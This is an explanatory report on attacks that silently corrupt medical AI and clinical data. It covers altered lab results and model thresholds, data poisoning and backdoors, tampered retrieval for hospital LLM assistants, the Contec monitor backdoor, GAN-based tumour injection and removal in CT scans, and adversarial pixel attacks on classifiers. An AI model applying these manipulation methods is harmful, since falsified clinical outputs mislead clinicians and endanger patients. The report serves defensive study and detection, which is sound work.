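# Cyberattacks that silently corrupt medical AI and mislead clinicians

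## How AI advice reaches a clinician and what an intruder can change

Medical AI is software that uses patterns in earlier patients' data to compute something about a patient, such as a suspected tumour on a scan, a ten-year risk of heart attack, a place on a waiting list or a summary of a long record. By December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than a thousand devices with machine learning, about three quarters of them for radiological imaging (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*). Much of this software is clinical decision support. Prictor's legal analysis of faulty systems, *WHERE DOES RESPONSIBILITY LIE?* (2022), describes this as software that applies algorithms to one patient's data and produces recommendations, while the clinician decides and acts.

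An intruder in a hospital's network can steal data, shut systems down, or leave everything running and change what the software computes or shows. Such a change is called silent corruption when the system keeps running, its outputs look plausible and nobody is alerted. Carelessness can also cause silent corruption, and most of the recorded examples in this section are accidents. They show that a wrong output can go unnoticed, sometimes for years, but they are not evidence that anyone has produced one on purpose.

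### One blood result, copied, blocked or changed

Information security aims to protect the confidentiality, availability and integrity of information. Confidentiality means that people without permission do not see it. A stolen copy of a maternity ward's records is a failure of confidentiality, or data breach. Availability means that people with permission can use the information when they need it. A prescribing system that will not open is a failure of availability, or outage. Integrity means that the information is still what it should be. In the United States, hospitals have a legal duty to protect all three under the eCFR's *Security standards*, part of the federal rules on electronic health information. Those rules, as reprinted by FindLaw, define integrity as meaning that data "have not been altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner". In a wider sense, integrity failures also include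 accidents, such as a clerk entering the wrong blood group.

In a hypothetical case, a woman comes to an emergency department with a fever. The laboratory measures her blood lactate at 4.0 millimoles per litre, about twice the upper limit of normal. This can be a sign of sepsis, the body's dangerous over-reaction to an infection.

If an intruder copies the result, her doctor still sees 4.0 and treats her correctly. Security staff may find the theft weeks later, or she may learn of it when her data turn up elsewhere. If the intruder blocks the result, as ransomware does when it encrypts a laboratory system, the ward finds out the same morning because a doctor is waiting for the number. The delay can do serious harm, but the staff know the result is missing and can telephone the laboratory or draw more blood.

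If the intruder changes 4.0 to 1.0, the doctor receives a result on time, in the usual place, with a value that many healthy people have. The first sign of trouble may be that the patient gets worse or that a second sample disagrees with the first, and a mixed-up tube could explain the disagreement. Of the three harms, only this one misleads bedside staff into doing the wrong thing without giving them a reason to check.

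### From the sample to the screen

Her result passes through several pieces of equipment, usually from different makers, before it becomes advice. It starts at the laboratory analyser (for another patient it might be a scanner, a heart monitor or a glucose meter). If someone tampers with the analyser's calibration, it produces a wrong number, which the rest of the equipment then processes correctly. Mitra and colleagues stress that an attacker can also feed a model false data through a connected device without tampering with the AI device itself. They judged 11 of 15 authorised devices susceptible to this. They analysed known weaknesses in connected equipment and did not attack working products, so their findings show where an attacker might get in but not how often an attack would succeed.

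An intruder can also change data as it crosses the hospital network. UC San Diego's *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives* (2018) describes a demonstration in which physicians and computer scientists built a testbed of laboratory devices, computers and servers, then altered blood results on their way to the record system. This was possible because hospitals often send such results as unencrypted text over networks that require no password. The team made normal results look like diabetic ketoacidosis, a severe complication of diabetes, or extremely low potassium. A doctor who believed the false results would order an insulin drip or intravenous potassium, either of which could kill a healthy patient. The demonstration did not involve a live hospital, and nobody was treated based on the false results.

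The result then goes into the electronic record or, if it is a scan, into the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and delivers images. An intruder in the record could alter a stored value, a drug list or an allergy, and a clinician would open a record that looks complete. Smaller changes matter too. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated several failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In one, an alert that should have prompted thyroid tests in patients on amiodarone, a heart drug, stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system, and clinicians could have seen only that no reminder appeared.

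Before a model can use the record, other software has to convert its units, dates and diagnosis codes and handle missing values. This step is called preprocessing, and hardly anyone on a ward sees it. The best recorded fault at this step occurred in British general practice. QRISK2 estimates a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke over ten years, and a record system named SystmOne had a built-in QRISK2 calculator that filled itself in from the patient's record. In April 2016 the supplier, TPP, identified errors in the way the software matched record codes to the calculator's fields. Geddes explained in *QRISK2 review process*, a letter from NHS England to practices, that scores since 2009 might be wrong. A doctor who cleared the form and typed the data in by hand got a correct score, because the formula itself was sound.

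TPP put the number of affected patients at about 260,000 to 270,000, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*. The British regulator, MHRA (2016), confirmed that some scores had been too high and others too low, but judged the overall risk to patients low. Most errors were small. They mattered chiefly when they moved a patient across the 10% risk threshold, above which English guidance offers statins if lifestyle changes do not help. Geddes conceded in the letter that nobody could know the correct untreated score for patients already on statins, because the drug had since lowered their cholesterol. General practitioners told Pulse, a trade magazine, that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP switched the tool off.

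After preprocessing, the model computes a score. An intruder who has altered the model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, can shift that score while the clinician still sees a figure in the usual format. A threshold then determines whether the score triggers a flag. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of cases from the US Veterans Affairs system, describes a laboratory test for which the software had no cutoff for "abnormal". A clinician who had asked to be notified only of abnormal results received no notification of one and missed it. The missing cutoff was an accident, but an intruder could produce the same effect by raising a cutoff.

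The last stage is the display, where an intruder could hide a flag, reorder a list or put one patient's score beside another's name while every stored number stays correct. The Veterans Affairs study also describes a similar fault that no attacker caused. Notifications disappeared once a clinician opened them, so anyone interrupted halfway lost track of the result.

### Why a false value yields an ordinary-looking answer

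A computer stops and prints an error when data break a rule that a programmer wrote, for example when a word appears where a number belongs. A false lactate of 1.0 breaks no such rule, so it doesn't trigger the error people expect from bad data.

A toy sepsis model with made-up numbers computes z = −5 + 1.5 × lactate and converts z into a probability with the standard formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The software raises a flag when p is above 0.5. The true lactate of 4.0 gives z = 1 and p = 0.73, so the flag appears. The false lactate of 1.0 gives z = −3.5 and p = 0.03, so no flag appears. The formula produces a probability for any lactate value and has no term for whether the laboratory actually measured that value.

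Other changes lead to the same blank screen. If the lactate stays at 4.0 but an intruder cuts the weight from 1.5 to 0.5, p falls to 0.05. If the intruder instead changes only the threshold, raising it to 0.8, the correct 0.73 no longer triggers a flag. The further upstream the change, the less a suspicious doctor has to check the advice against. After a change to the weight or threshold, the laboratory page still shows 4.0, which contradicts the missing flag. Altering the lactate removes that contradiction, because the page and the model both draw on the same false number.

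The same holds for real models, which have far more inputs and weights. A classifier with two categories, benign and malignant, splits all its probability between them and has no output for "someone has edited this image". *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks* (Kiener, 2020) describes changes to an image, too slight for the eye to see, that move a model from over 99% confidence in the right answer to over 99% confidence in the wrong one. An image changed this way is an adversarial input. Unlike the forged lactate, it still looks true to a human reader. Developers can add a check for inputs unlike anything in the training data, which would catch an absurd value but would probably miss a forged one in the middle of the normal range.

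### Changes before deployment and changes in use

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by when they happen. During training, an attacker may control some of the training examples, their labels, the model's weights or the code. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies examples so that the model learns something false. Malicious code can also enter the finished product through a supplier's component, which for a hospital includes a vendor's update. Once the model is deployed, the attacker manipulates its inputs.

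For a hospital, the difference is mostly in how far a fault spreads and where to look for it. A fault introduced in training is part of the product, so it reaches every site that installs the product. Checking that a site's copy matches the vendor's will not reveal the fault, because the vendor's copy has it too. Acceptance tests on ordinary cases may expose a model that has become worse in general. They will tend to miss a backdoor, a learned fault that appears only when a particular trigger is present, because the test cases do not contain the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attacker must act both during training, to teach the model the trigger, and during use, to present it.

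While a system is in use, an intruder can change as little as one value for one patient on one afternoon, and may be able to restore the true value afterwards. Inputs, thresholds, the display and retrieved documents can all be changed this way. Retrieved documents matter more as hospitals adopt assistants built on large language models. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, model such an assistant as a web application, a source of patient records, the language model, outside resources (such as translators and medical knowledge bases), and an orchestrator, the software that passes material among them. Whatever the orchestrator fetches becomes part of the model's input, so someone who can edit a reference page can influence advice without entering the hospital's network.

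The distinction between the two periods is not strict. Mitra and colleagues point out that attackers can modify a model's parameters through compromised configuration files, and an intruder could do that to a model that has been in use for a year.

### What a log entry proves

Hospitals keep audit logs of which account did what and when, and an investigator would start there. An entry ties a change to an account, but it doesn't establish whether the account's owner made the change or whether the change was correct. Nagaraja and Bahsi include stolen credentials and hijacked sessions among the threats to a hospital AI assistant, and either would leave entries under the name of a real doctor or administrator.

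Log entries for machine accounts prove even less. If someone alters the lactate between the laboratory and the record, the record system's log accurately shows that the laboratory connection filed a result, as it does all day. An honest employee can also make a harmful change. In one of the failures that Wright and colleagues traced, the alert for lead screening in children stopped after someone inadvertently edited its rule, and a log would show that edit as permitted.

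Kiener adds that an attack on a model's input leaves no trace in the AI system, since nobody has touched it. Investigators may find an intrusion into the store that held the images and still be unable to tell whether the intruder altered any of them. A comparison with something out of the intruder's reach, such as the analyser's own memory or a fresh blood sample, would settle the matter, but someone has to suspect the number first.

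### Advice, ranking and action

How far a corrupted output gets before a person examines it depends on what the hospital lets the software do. The mildest case is software that only gives advice. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a legal paper on automated decisions, gives the example of a tool that classifies a skin lesion as benign or malignant while the doctor looks at the same photograph. If the tool is wrong, the doctor can see the evidence in the photograph. At the other extreme, software carries out decisions without anyone approving each step. In automated insulin delivery, for example, an algorithm controls the pump, though Mitra and colleagues note that the systems on the market do not yet use machine learning.

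Triage software sorts scans or patients by urgency, and its order takes effect without anyone's sign-off. It is a form of semi-autonomous clinical decision support, which ranks, flags or recommends, and so shapes what a clinician does first, while the clinician keeps the final decision. That decision may come too late to prevent harm, for example when a radiologist correctly reads a scan four hours late because it was at the bottom of the list. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots and AI in clinical care, argues against a single label for autonomy. It separates what the AI can recommend or prioritise, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves it.

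Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Experiments have begun to measure how strong this bias is in physicians when the advice is wrong.

Prictor cites research in which clinicians disabled or ignored between 49% and 96% of alerts because there were so many. This habit makes a false warning less likely to mislead them, but it doesn't protect them when a warning is missing. Wright and colleagues found that alerts which fail to fire are particularly difficult to detect. Prictor describes a case at South Korea's largest acute care hospital, which had introduced software to warn about or block dangerous drug orders. Nine orders above the maximum dose still occurred during the study, and a doctor who relied on the software could have taken the lack of a warning as approval. Staff re-examined the program and found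 an error, and no more such orders appeared after they corrected it.

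## What recorded hospital intrusions did and did not alter

Public accounts of hospital intrusions mostly concern stolen records and systems that stopped working. Between 2024 and 2026, intruders copied patient records from the American software supplier Cerner, and ransomware halted work at Synnovis, a London laboratory provider, and at the University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC). In a fourth case, US agencies warned that outsiders could take control of a bedside monitor made by the Chinese company Contec. The official statements on these cases contain no report of a falsified clinical value and very little about whether anyone looked for one.

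### Records copied from Cerner's old servers

Oracle bought Cerner, which supplies electronic record systems to hospitals, in 2022 and renamed it Oracle Health. It was still moving hospitals' data off old Cerner servers in early 2025 when an intruder got into some of those servers. Digital Health's *US patient data reportedly stolen following Oracle Health breach* quotes a private notice in which Oracle told customers that the intruder had used a customer's compromised credentials sometime after 22 January and copied data to a remote server. According to the notice, Oracle became aware of the breach on or around 20 February.

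OSF Saint Clare Medical Center in Princeton, Illinois, was one of the affected hospitals. Drawing on the hospital's letter to patients, Freskos (2025) reported in *Data breach exposes sensitive patient information across multiple OSF facilities* that the stolen data may have included names, Social Security numbers, diagnoses, medications, test results and images, but that the intruder did not enter any system the hospital ran itself. According to *3 more health systems affected by Oracle Health breach* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025), Cerner told the hospital about the breach on 29 September and supplied a list of patients on 3 November. Investigators had asked for the delay. If the intruder had also altered records, doctors relying on them would have had no warning for more than seven months after Oracle noticed the intrusion.

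The 2025 Oracle Health breach affected nearly 20 million people, by the latest count (Kovacs, 2026). That figure comes from information from the Texas Attorney General, as reported by Bloomberg, and nobody has independently verified it (HIPAA Journal, *Almost 20 Million Individuals Affected by 2025 Data Breach at Oracle Health/Cerner*).

Freskos's account of the OSF letter mentions no check that the records were still correct. WMCHealth published its notice in full, and *Notice of Vendor Incident* (2026) covers what the intruder obtained, when Cerner reported it and how to enrol in credit monitoring. WMCHealth states that the incident did not disrupt care, but not whether anyone compared the data with an earlier copy. Sharp HealthCare comes closest to an accuracy check in its *Notice of Oracle Health/Cerner security incident*, where it asks patients to report inaccuracies in statements from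 their providers and insurers. That might expose a thief who obtained treatment under someone else's name, but it would be unlikely to reveal a changed potassium result from three years ago. Hospitals write these notices to tell patients about exposed information, so the lack of a statement about accuracy doesn't prove that Cerner's investigators never checked.

Copying data requires only permission to read it, and it is unclear from these notices whether the stolen credentials also allowed the intruder to change it. This matters especially because some of the data was waiting for migration. If someone had deleted a penicillin allergy on the old server, the migration would have copied the incomplete allergy list into the new system, where it would look like the original. Nobody has reported that this happened.

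### Late results in London, closed clinics in Mississippi

Synnovis manages laboratories for hospitals and general practices in south-east London. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) reports that attackers encrypted its files in June 2024, causing months of disruption. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that the attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments and that the attackers also stole patient data. Patient Safety Learning, citing a Health Service Journal report, says hospitals cancelled more than a thousand operations because the laboratories could not report results.

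King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust later investigated the unexpected death of a patient during the attack. Its spokesperson, quoted in The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*, said the investigation had found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result". Claims Journal calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. The spokesperson did not name the other factors, so the statement supports the claim that delay contributed to the death, but not that the attack alone caused it.

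The University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC) first noticed a problem on 19 February 2026, when "one of our IT systems started not working properly," the vice chancellor, LouAnn Woodward, told reporters (Muhammad, 2026, *The University of Mississippi Medical Center hit by ransomware attack*). The attack reached the Epic electronic record system, and UMMC closed its clinics across the state. On the first day, Woodward could not tell the Mississippi Free Press (2026) what health information the attackers might have compromised. The clinics reopened on 2 March, once staff could open patient records again (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

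UMMC came closer than the others to announcing a check. Woodward said it had taken all its systems offline until staff could test them (Michigan Public, 2026). Such testing can show that malicious software is gone and that the record system opens, prints and sends orders, but it doesn't necessarily include comparing any patient's potassium or insulin dose with an independent copy. As Cybersecurity Dive summarises it, the reopening announcement was about access to records. The King's College statement doesn't mention comparing restored results either, but it was about one death, not the laboratory's recovery.

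### The Contec monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays a patient's heart rate and rhythm, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate. An outside researcher reported a vulnerability in it to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. While testing a fix, CISA's staff also found a backdoor in the monitor's built-in software, which they described in *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025).

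The software contained a function that contacted a fixed internet address, fetched whatever files it found there and copied them over the monitor's own. The address belonged to a university with no apparent link to the manufacturer or to any hospital. CISA argued that this was very unlikely to be an ordinary update mechanism, because it neither checked where new files came from nor recorded which version it installed. The function also switched on the monitor's network connection if someone had turned it off. CISA's team saw monitors trying to reach the address but did not see any communication with it. In a separate test on a simulated network, the monitor began sending out an invented patient's data as soon as it started up.

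Researchers at the security company Claroty bought a monitor, examined its software and found much the same behaviour, but they explained it differently. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* reports that Contec and its resellers print the address in their manuals, which tell hospitals to assign it to the central monitoring server on their internal network. On this reading, Contec meant the monitor to connect to a server inside the hospital and carelessly chose a public internet address that belongs to someone else. The researchers could trigger the update only by pressing a button on the monitor as it started, and they found no file server at the address. They concluded that the most likely explanation was a highly insecure design, with no sign of malicious intent.

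The manuals are good evidence against a secret channel, since a company hiding one would have little reason to print its address. They don't explain why the function installed files without any checks, but bad engineering could account for that. CISA revised its advisory on 25 February as *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* (2025). It kept the word "backdoor" but now wrote that the function "could serve as a backdoor" and noted that someone had to start an update from the monitor's menu. It also credited Claroty with reporting another hidden function, the one that depends on the button.

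Another flaw in the same advisory may matter more to a hospital. It lets an attacker run code on the monitor by sending it malformed network messages. CISA rated its severity 9.8 out of 10, on the assumption that the attack requires no action from anyone at the bedside. Neither Claroty's point about the button nor the argument over intent applies to this flaw. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) warned that an attacker could take over a monitor and corrupt its data, and could do this to every vulnerable monitor on a network at once. Claroty's researchers had already faked a patient's vital signs on one of these monitors at a conference in 2022.

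False vital signs could also distort a patient's early warning score. The software that calculates this score gives each vital sign points according to how far it is from normal, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the total reaches a threshold. In a simplified version with a threshold of 5, a patient with pneumonia might be breathing 26 times a minute (3 points), with blood oxygen at 93% (2 points) and a heart rate of 104 (1 point). The total is 6, so the software alerts a doctor. If a compromised monitor reports 16 breaths a minute, the breathing rate earns no points, the total falls to 3 and the software sends no alert. Where the score also determines how often nurses take observations, the false total delays the next check too. An attacker could also raise scores, and staff who answer many false alerts may become slower to answer real ones.

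This scenario is hypothetical. Claroty found that the monitor can send its readings to other hospital systems, but neither Claroty nor the two agencies describe a hospital where a Contec monitor feeds an automated score. Adding up the score requires no machine learning, but a model that predicted deterioration from the same readings would receive the same false number.

The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths connected with the flaws, and CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting them. The FDA did ask clinicians to look for mismatches between the vital signs on the display and the patient's actual condition, which is the only check on clinical data that any official body recommended in these four cases. A nurse can count breaths and feel a pulse, but needs a second device to check blood oxygen. The FDA's notice contains no results from such comparisons. A hospital could not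 easily find out what had been changed, because the update function keeps no record of which files it replaced. Unplugging the network cable stops further interference but does not restore the original files.

In July 2025 the FDA announced a patch that removes all of the monitor's networking, so staff can read it only at the bedside. It is less clear how many hospitals have acted. After inspecting Contec that June, the agency complained in a warning letter that the company had not verified whether customers understood what the recall required (FDA, *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd*, 2025). The dispute over intent has had little effect in Washington. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the FDA in May 2026 that the device "was programmed to allow unverified users to remotely control" it, and he did not mention Claroty's explanation. He also asked for a review of older Chinese-made devices (Cotton,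 2026).

### Has anyone corrupted a clinical AI system on purpose?

None of these four cases is a documented example of an attack that corrupted medical AI. The intruders took records and stopped services, and the Contec warnings concern a device that someone could manipulate. No official statement about the cases describes an altered model, a changed threshold or false AI advice. The deliberate alterations described here were demonstrations by researchers. The San Diego team changed blood results, and Claroty faked vital signs. Researchers also demonstrated an attack involving CT scans in an authorised penetration test. Four cases are not enough to rule out a real attack on medical AI elsewhere.

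Money is one possible reason for the thin record, because extortion requires the victim to know about the attack, which would defeat silent sabotage. Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle Health server breach leads to hospital extortions, reports say* covered reports that hospitals faced demands after the Cerner theft. Union Health, an Indiana provider, heard from someone who claimed to hold its patients' data, and concluded that the data had probably come from Oracle Health, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Indiana health system*. At UMMC, the ransomware group Medusa claimed responsibility and demanded $800,000, according to *Medusa Ransomware Closes 35 UMMC Clinics Statewide for Nine Days, Demands $800K*, an entry that the Campus Alert Archive itself rates "medium confidence". Security experts in Shaw Local's *Hospital cyberattacks grow more sophisticated as AI lowers barriers* (2026) say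 hospitals are good targets for extortion because patients cannot wait.

This explanation is plausible for criminal gangs, but not for a hostile state, an employee with a grudge or someone who wants to harm one particular patient, because they are not seeking a ransom. The attacks that reach the news are also largely those that victims could not miss, so a list of extortion cases would look much the same whether quiet sabotage was absent or undetected.

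The other possibility is that such attacks happen and nobody recognises them, but the evidence for this is indirect. The intruder may have had access to Cerner's servers for about four weeks before Oracle noticed, and Union Health learned of the theft only because someone contacted it. The accidental errors in the QRISK2 calculator went unnoticed for years. Hospitals can therefore miss both an intruder and a wrong output for a long time. The QRISK2 case is also weak evidence against widespread hidden sabotage, because a fault that widespread was eventually discovered, although a single altered result in a patient who was already very ill might never be.

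The two explanations can both be true. Few attackers may have a reason to corrupt clinical data quietly, and hospitals may be badly placed to notice the few who do. The evidence for the first is better because it rests on actual demands for money, while the evidence for the second rests mainly on what hospitals failed to notice in other circumstances. Hospitals could help distinguish between the two by routinely checking clinical values after intrusions and publishing the results. If they kept finding nothing for some years, unrecognised attacks would be much less plausible, at least for large-scale tampering.

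### What a restored system may still contain

A backup copies whatever the system held at the time, including any false data. Suppose an intruder enters a record system on 22 January, deletes a patient's penicillin allergy on 1 February and encrypts everything on 20 February. Restoring the backup from 19 February ends the outage, but the allergy is still missing from the patient's record. Any decision-support tool that checks prescriptions against the allergy list will then approve penicillin for that patient.

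Restoring the backup from 21 January would bring back the allergy record but erase a month of genuine results, prescriptions and notes. Staff would have to re-enter these from paper or other systems, and would make some mistakes. Choosing that backup also requires knowing when the intrusion began. WMCHealth's notice dates the Cerner intrusion to "at least as early as" 22 January 2025, so it may have started earlier. A "clean" backup usually means one free of malicious software, but it can still contain a false blood group.

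A file hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's entire content. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different code. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that two different files share a code by accident is about 1 in 10^77. If a hospital recorded the hash of a model's weights at installation, it can recalculate the hash after an attack, and a match shows that the weights have not changed since. The same method works for alert thresholds, program files and archived scans, which should change only with authorisation.

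A matching hash shows only that the file is the same as the reference copy, so a model that was faulty when the hospital installed it will still pass. An intruder who can alter both the file and the stored hash can make them match, so the reference hash must be kept where the intruder can't reach it. Hashing a whole live record system is of little use, because every new blood result changes the hash. A hospital can instead hash each result as it arrives, or compare two backups and list the differences. Most differences will come from routine work, but a laboratory value from last year that has changed since the last backup needs an explanation. Comparing backups finds only changes made after a result was stored. If someone altered the value before it reached the record, both backups will contain the same false value.

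Staff can detect data that changed after leaving an instrument by comparing the value in the record with the one in the laboratory analyser's memory, or an archived scan with any copy still on the scanner. A mismatch shows that the data changed, but not whether an intruder or a faulty interface changed it. A match is reassuring only if the instrument was right. If a compromised Contec monitor produced a false heart rate, the record would match the monitor. For some tests, the laboratory can get around this by retesting a stored blood sample, provided it still has the sample and the sample has not degraded, but staff cannot remeasure a past heart rate.

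A hospital cannot do this for every value, so it would have to check a sample. If a fraction f of the records is false and staff check n records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 300 gives a 26% chance and checking 3,000 gives 95%. If an intruder has altered only three records in a million, checking 3,000 gives a chance of less than 1%. Staff would do better to start with the records where a false value could do most harm, such as allergies, blood groups and insulin doses, and with patients whose condition doesn't fit their results.

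## CT scans altered inside a hospital network

A CT scanner X-rays the body from many angles, and a computer turns the measurements into hundreds of cross-sections that form a three-dimensional image. The scanner's workstation sends this image to the PACS, where a radiologist opens it, perhaps hours later. Anyone who alters the file before then can change what the radiologist sees.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in a working hospital that an outsider could access scans on this route. In a separate experiment, they altered scans from a public collection and tested whether these would mislead radiologists and a cancer-screening model. No radiologist diagnosed a patient from a scan that the team had altered on the hospital's network.

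### The test in the hospital

With the hospital's full permission, the researchers entered the scanner room after hours and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the scanner's workstation and the PACS. The device passed the traffic on as usual and let them read it. They then scanned a medical dummy to see what they could intercept.

The dummy's images crossed the network twice. One copy went unencrypted to an internal web viewer. The other went to the PACS storage server over TLS, the protocol that normally encrypts web traffic, but the researchers were surprised to find that they could read it too. The paper doesn't explain why. One possibility is a bad configuration, because TLS 1.2, the version in use, has settings that check messages for changes without hiding their contents. With such a setting, an eavesdropper could read a scan but would struggle to change it unnoticed,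 so the unencrypted copy is better evidence that tampering was possible. According to the abstract, the team manipulated scans on the network as well as intercepting them, but the paper describes only the interception in detail.

Within ten minutes, the researchers had also collected more than 27 staff members' usernames and passwords, which crossed the network unencrypted. An intruder with a radiologist's password might not need a device on the cable.

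The team reported the weaknesses to the hospital and to the supplier of its PACS software, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide. The supplier replied that its hospitals did not encrypt PACS traffic because "it is not common practice", and that some of the systems could not encrypt at all. Mirsky and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption to old scanners, portals and databases that cannot handle encrypted connections, and to some hospitals' mistaken belief that a PACS without a direct internet connection doesn't need it. Such a PACS is still usually connected to the hospital's internal network, where an assistant's computer may have access to both the PACS and email. The researchers also found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers that anyone could reach from the internet.

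### How software adds or removes a tumour

The "GAN" in the paper's title stands for generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or came from the generator. Each round of training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart better and the generator to make that harder. After training, only the generator is needed.

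Mirsky and colleagues trained their generators to fill gaps in lung scans. The software cuts out a cube of the scan measuring 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on each side, then blanks a cube in its center measuring 16 voxels on each side. The generator fills the blank to match the surrounding tissue, and the software puts the larger cube back into the scan.

The training examples determine whether a generator adds or removes a tumour. One generator was trained only on cubes containing nodules at least 10 millimetres across, a size that can indicate cancer, so it fills any blank with a nodule. The other was trained on cubes with harmless specks less than 3 millimetres across, so it replaces a blanked-out tumour with tissue that looks healthy. The blank covers only 4,096 of the roughly 157 million voxels a lung scan can contain, about 0.003%, so nearly all of what the radiologist sees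 is genuine.

A simpler method is to cut a real tumour out of one patient's scan and paste it into another's. When the team automated this and showed one radiologist ten such scans mixed with ten genuine ones, the radiologist recognised all ten forgeries but also called three genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours cut through airways, and their image noise didn't match the rest of the scan because noise varies between scanners. The generator avoids both faults by working from the surrounding tissue.

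### Three radiologists and one screening model

The team recruited three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience. In the first trial, they diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that any had been altered. Ten scans showed real cancer, ten showed none, 30 contained injected nodules, and 30 had had every nodule removed by the software. In the second trial, the radiologists knew about the attack and examined 20 more scans, five of each kind. The team also gave the same scans to a screening model that had won a million-dollar lung cancer competition in 2017.

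The three radiologists and the model made one mistake in 80 readings of untouched scans. On scans with injected nodules, they diagnosed cancer in 119 of 120 readings, so the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time. The paper reports a 95.8% success rate for removal, but its counts of diagnoses suggest 89%, because the readers missed the removed cancer in 107 of 120 readings. The model still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans with removals, as many as the best radiologist, so the paper's description of it as completely fooled is true only for the injected nodules.

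Only one radiologist reported anything odd, some noise in one of the removals. The radiologists agreed that all of the injected cases needed some follow-up and that about a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

Warning the radiologists reduced the success rate of injection to 70%, but that of removal only to 90%. This is probably because a suspicious radiologist can examine a visible nodule for signs of forgery, but to catch a removal would have to distrust every patch of normal lung. The warned radiologists also made many false accusations and had little confidence in their answers. The paper's introduction gives different figures for this trial, 60% for injection and 87% for removal. *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a briefing from the US health department (HHS), repeats those figures.

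The study tested only three radiologists. Mirsky and colleagues argue that adding more would probably not have changed the results, because the three agreed closely, but their agreement doesn't show that other radiologists would read the scans the same way. Each category in the second trial also contained only five scans. The study covered one disease, and the screening model dates from 2017. A newer model might score differently, although there is no obvious reason why a program that looks for nodules would reject one that radiologists accept.

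The attack may also have been harder to detect in the experiment than in a hospital, since the paper doesn't mention that the readers had earlier scans or clinical notes. A radiologist who knows that a patient had a 12-millimetre nodule in March would be puzzled to find clear lungs in April. But someone having a first screening scan has no earlier image to compare. After an injection, an unaltered repeat scan would show no nodule, which gives doctors a chance to discover the fraud before they operate. After a removal, the patient goes home and may not have another scan until symptoms appear.

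### False anatomy and adversarial pixels

CT-GAN changes what a scan shows, whereas older kinds of adversarial input look unchanged to a person and exploit how a model combines pixels.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues tried the pixel method on three classifiers of their own, modelled on leading medical systems. The classifiers detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. The attacks were highly successful whether or not the attacker knew the model's internal details.

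To make an adversarial image, software calculates for each pixel whether a slightly brighter or darker value would push the model towards a wrong answer. It moves every pixel a tiny step in that direction and repeats the process, keeping the total change too small to see. A toy model shows why this works. Suppose the model multiplies each of 50,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Moving each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.0001 per pixel, or 5 in total. With the formula from the earlier sepsis example, a score of −3 (a 5% probability of disease) becomes +2 (88%). Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.02. Real networks are more complicated than one sum, but they consist largely of linear pieces, which Finlayson and colleagues cite as the usual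 explanation for the weakness.

A specialist may catch such an attack easily, because the model's answer doesn't match the anatomy in the image (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*). This only helps if a specialist looks at the scan in time, and triage software may already have put it last in the queue.

There may also be no specialist involved. Finlayson and colleagues were chiefly worried about fraud. They expected insurers to require an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before paying. A dishonest clinic could then alter its own images before submitting them, without breaking into anything. It could instead submit an image of another patient who has the disease, but retinas and chest X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could detect the swap. An adversarial image would still match the right patient.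 The clinic could also choose borderline cases, where experts already disagree and a second opinion would settle little.

Zhou and colleagues studied mammograms with false anatomy, which, like CT-GAN's altered scans, are meant to deceive both the doctor and the model. They trained a model to detect breast cancer, then used generative networks to insert cancerous tissue into normal images and remove it from others. Of the 363 images the model had originally classified correctly, it misclassified 251 (69.1%) after they were altered. Removing cancer fooled the model far more often than inserting it, in 42 of 44 cases compared with 209 of 319. However, the model had originally recognised only 44 of 74 real cancers, and a model that misses many cancers may be easier to fool into missing more.

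Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real or fake, without having to make a diagnosis. Each spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and tried again with new ones. Two improved, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced dropped from 44% to 27%. One of the two who improved also recognised only 49% of genuine mammograms as real, down from 65%. The pairs came without any explanation, so better teaching might achieve more.

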